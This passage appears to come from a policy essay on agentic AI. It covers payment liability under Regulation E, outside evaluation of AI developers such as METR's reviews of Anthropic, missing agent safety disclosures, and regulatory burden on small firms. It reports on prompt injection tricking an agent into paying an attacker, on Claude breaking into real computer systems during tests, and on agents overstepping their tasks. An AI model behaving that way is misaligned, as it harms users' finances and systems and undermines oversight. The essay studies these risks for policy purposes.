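| An attacker tricks her agent into paying | Unsettled |

The rule about the relative comes from the official interpretation of Regulation E (*12 C.F.R. Supplement I to Part 205*), which governs electronic transfers from bank accounts. Lawyers disagree about how far it extends to software. In *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), the law firm Goodwin considers it largely settled between customer and bank that someone who hands her credentials to a third party, "human or AI", is responsible for what follows. But Lande warns in *New Reg E Liability* (2026) that AI agents could dramatically increase what banks have to pay.

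The statute's wording allows both views. As the National Law Review quotes it, an unauthorised transfer is one started by "a person other than the consumer" without actual authority. Software isn't a person, so a court could regard the agent as the customer's tool, in which case she made the payment herself and has to bear the cost. If the court decides instead that the company running the agent made the payment, it must then ask whether she gave that company access. A prompt injection is harder still, because the customer gave access to the agent that made the payment but not to the attacker.

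Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* describes a more ordinary case, in which a customer tells an agent to buy something cheap and it buys something expensive. The rule has no category for this, because it assumes that she either authorised the transaction or didn't. Disputing the card charge doesn't help much either, because the seller delivered exactly what the agent ordered. That leaves a claim against the agent's provider, which Goodwin regards as the real area of risk. Desai and Riedl expect providers' terms of service to disclaim perfect performance, as other software companies' terms do.

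A provider could choose to cover such mistakes. Suppose its agent makes one wrong purchase in 500, and each costs £40 to put right. That averages 8p per purchase, which the provider could easily add to its price. Covering mistakes would also give the provider a reason to reduce the error rate, and an insurer that covered the provider would have a reason to measure it. But a refund can only replace money, so it would not have helped Matt Robb after an agent gave out his address.

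Protection of this kind may encourage people to delegate. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for American banks, argues in a white paper that the law behind Regulation E gave people the confidence to start paying electronically. Congress passed the law in 1978, when electronic payments were new, so if this account is right, legal protection came before a long record of success and helped to create one. But the convenience of cash machines might explain the growth of electronic payments equally well, and the association has an interest in how Congress writes the next rules. Stewart Gloster, Dhamani and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Issues Could Make or Break Agentic Commerce*, similarly predict that people won't delegate important tasks to systems whose decisions they can't contest. They offer no data, but the shoppers Accenture surveyed said they wanted a clear remedy before giving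 agents more freedom.

### Letting outsiders inspect

Users can't test a model for dangerous behaviour themselves, so they depend on what developers and outside evaluators tell them. One example of an outside evaluation is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. It examines Anthropic's claim that there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions.

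The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They had less faith in the company's safeguards and training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. If a model is safe because of what it can't do, its harmless record is little evidence that a more capable successor will be safe. The review concerned catastrophes, so the tenant can't learn from it whether her agent might renew a lease.

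For their review, Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company had the right to veto publication or remove any part of the review, though it removed nothing. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that the company had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and said that evaluators shouldn't own shares in a company they assess or depend on it financially.

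Giving inspectors more access has not meant more public evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that evidence had been redacted. It used the same access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but said they might already have crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. Readers have to take much of this on trust, whereas anyone willing to spend the time can repeat most of the IIHS calculation from published crash reports.

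SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Gyges's reasons are that METR has too few staff, that it has too many social ties to people at AI companies, some of whom share its office building, and that its authority lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. The last is the most serious, because METR can only publish its findings or withdraw, whereas California's regulators could order Waymo off the freeways.

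Outside inspection can help uncover problems even when the inspector has no authority. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during tests, and found three. The search had missed some relevant transcripts, which contained a fourth break-in. Staff noticed the omission only while gathering material for METR, so METR's involvement helped to correct the record before its evaluators had read any of the material.

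Inspectors also need to know what to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature. An accountant checks a company's figures against agreed standards, but there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra thinks the evidence should be public so that researchers can develop such standards. This objection is weaker for everyday agents, because outsiders already know how to count deleted files and unauthorised purchases.

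Developers publish little about the safety of their AI agents. The AI Agent Index, a survey by researchers at several universities, examined what was publicly known about 30 prominent agents at the end of 2025. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Crucial safety info missing on AI agents* (2026), 25 had no published internal safety results and 23 had no public information about third-party testing. Developers disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 13 most autonomous agents: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

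A safety test of the underlying model isn't a good substitute for testing the product, because the same model overstepped 25 times as often in one coding product as in another. Leon Staufer, the lead researcher, says in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that developers are much more open about what their agents can do than about their safety, and calls this a weaker form of "safety washing". Some companies may have published more since, and some may have run tests they didn't publish, but users can't take unpublished tests into account.

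### Whether early rules would protect large firms

Requiring permits, inspections and insurance could make it harder for small companies to compete. If an annual inspection costs $2 million, a provider with 10 million users pays 20 cents per user, while one with 100,000 users pays $20. Early rules may also favor existing products and the companies that helped write the rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, doubts that a leaked bill Anthropic had drafted would have been better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

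Schneier replies that the market won't produce social trust by itself, because companies profit from spying on their users and spending too little on security. The history of online shopping suggests he overstates this, since Amazon and eBay built many of their own protections. But large companies can offer such protections more easily. Without public records to compare, a cautious user will probably choose a name she knows, and a start-up can't promise refunds as credibly as Amazon can. So having no rules may also favour large firms. Schneier also proposes that universities, nonprofits or governments build AI models, to give people an alternative to corporate ones.

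The objection applies most strongly to permits, which keep a company out of the market until it has paid to qualify. It applies much less to a requirement to publish how many tasks of each type an agent attempted and how many went wrong. Most providers already log what their agents do, so counting tasks should cost them little, although agreeing on a definition of failure would take work. A small company whose agent only books appointments could then show that its agent does this more reliably than a famous general-purpose agent. Regulators could save inspections for agents that can move large sums or sign contracts, just as California licenses driverless cars but not robot vacuum cleaners.
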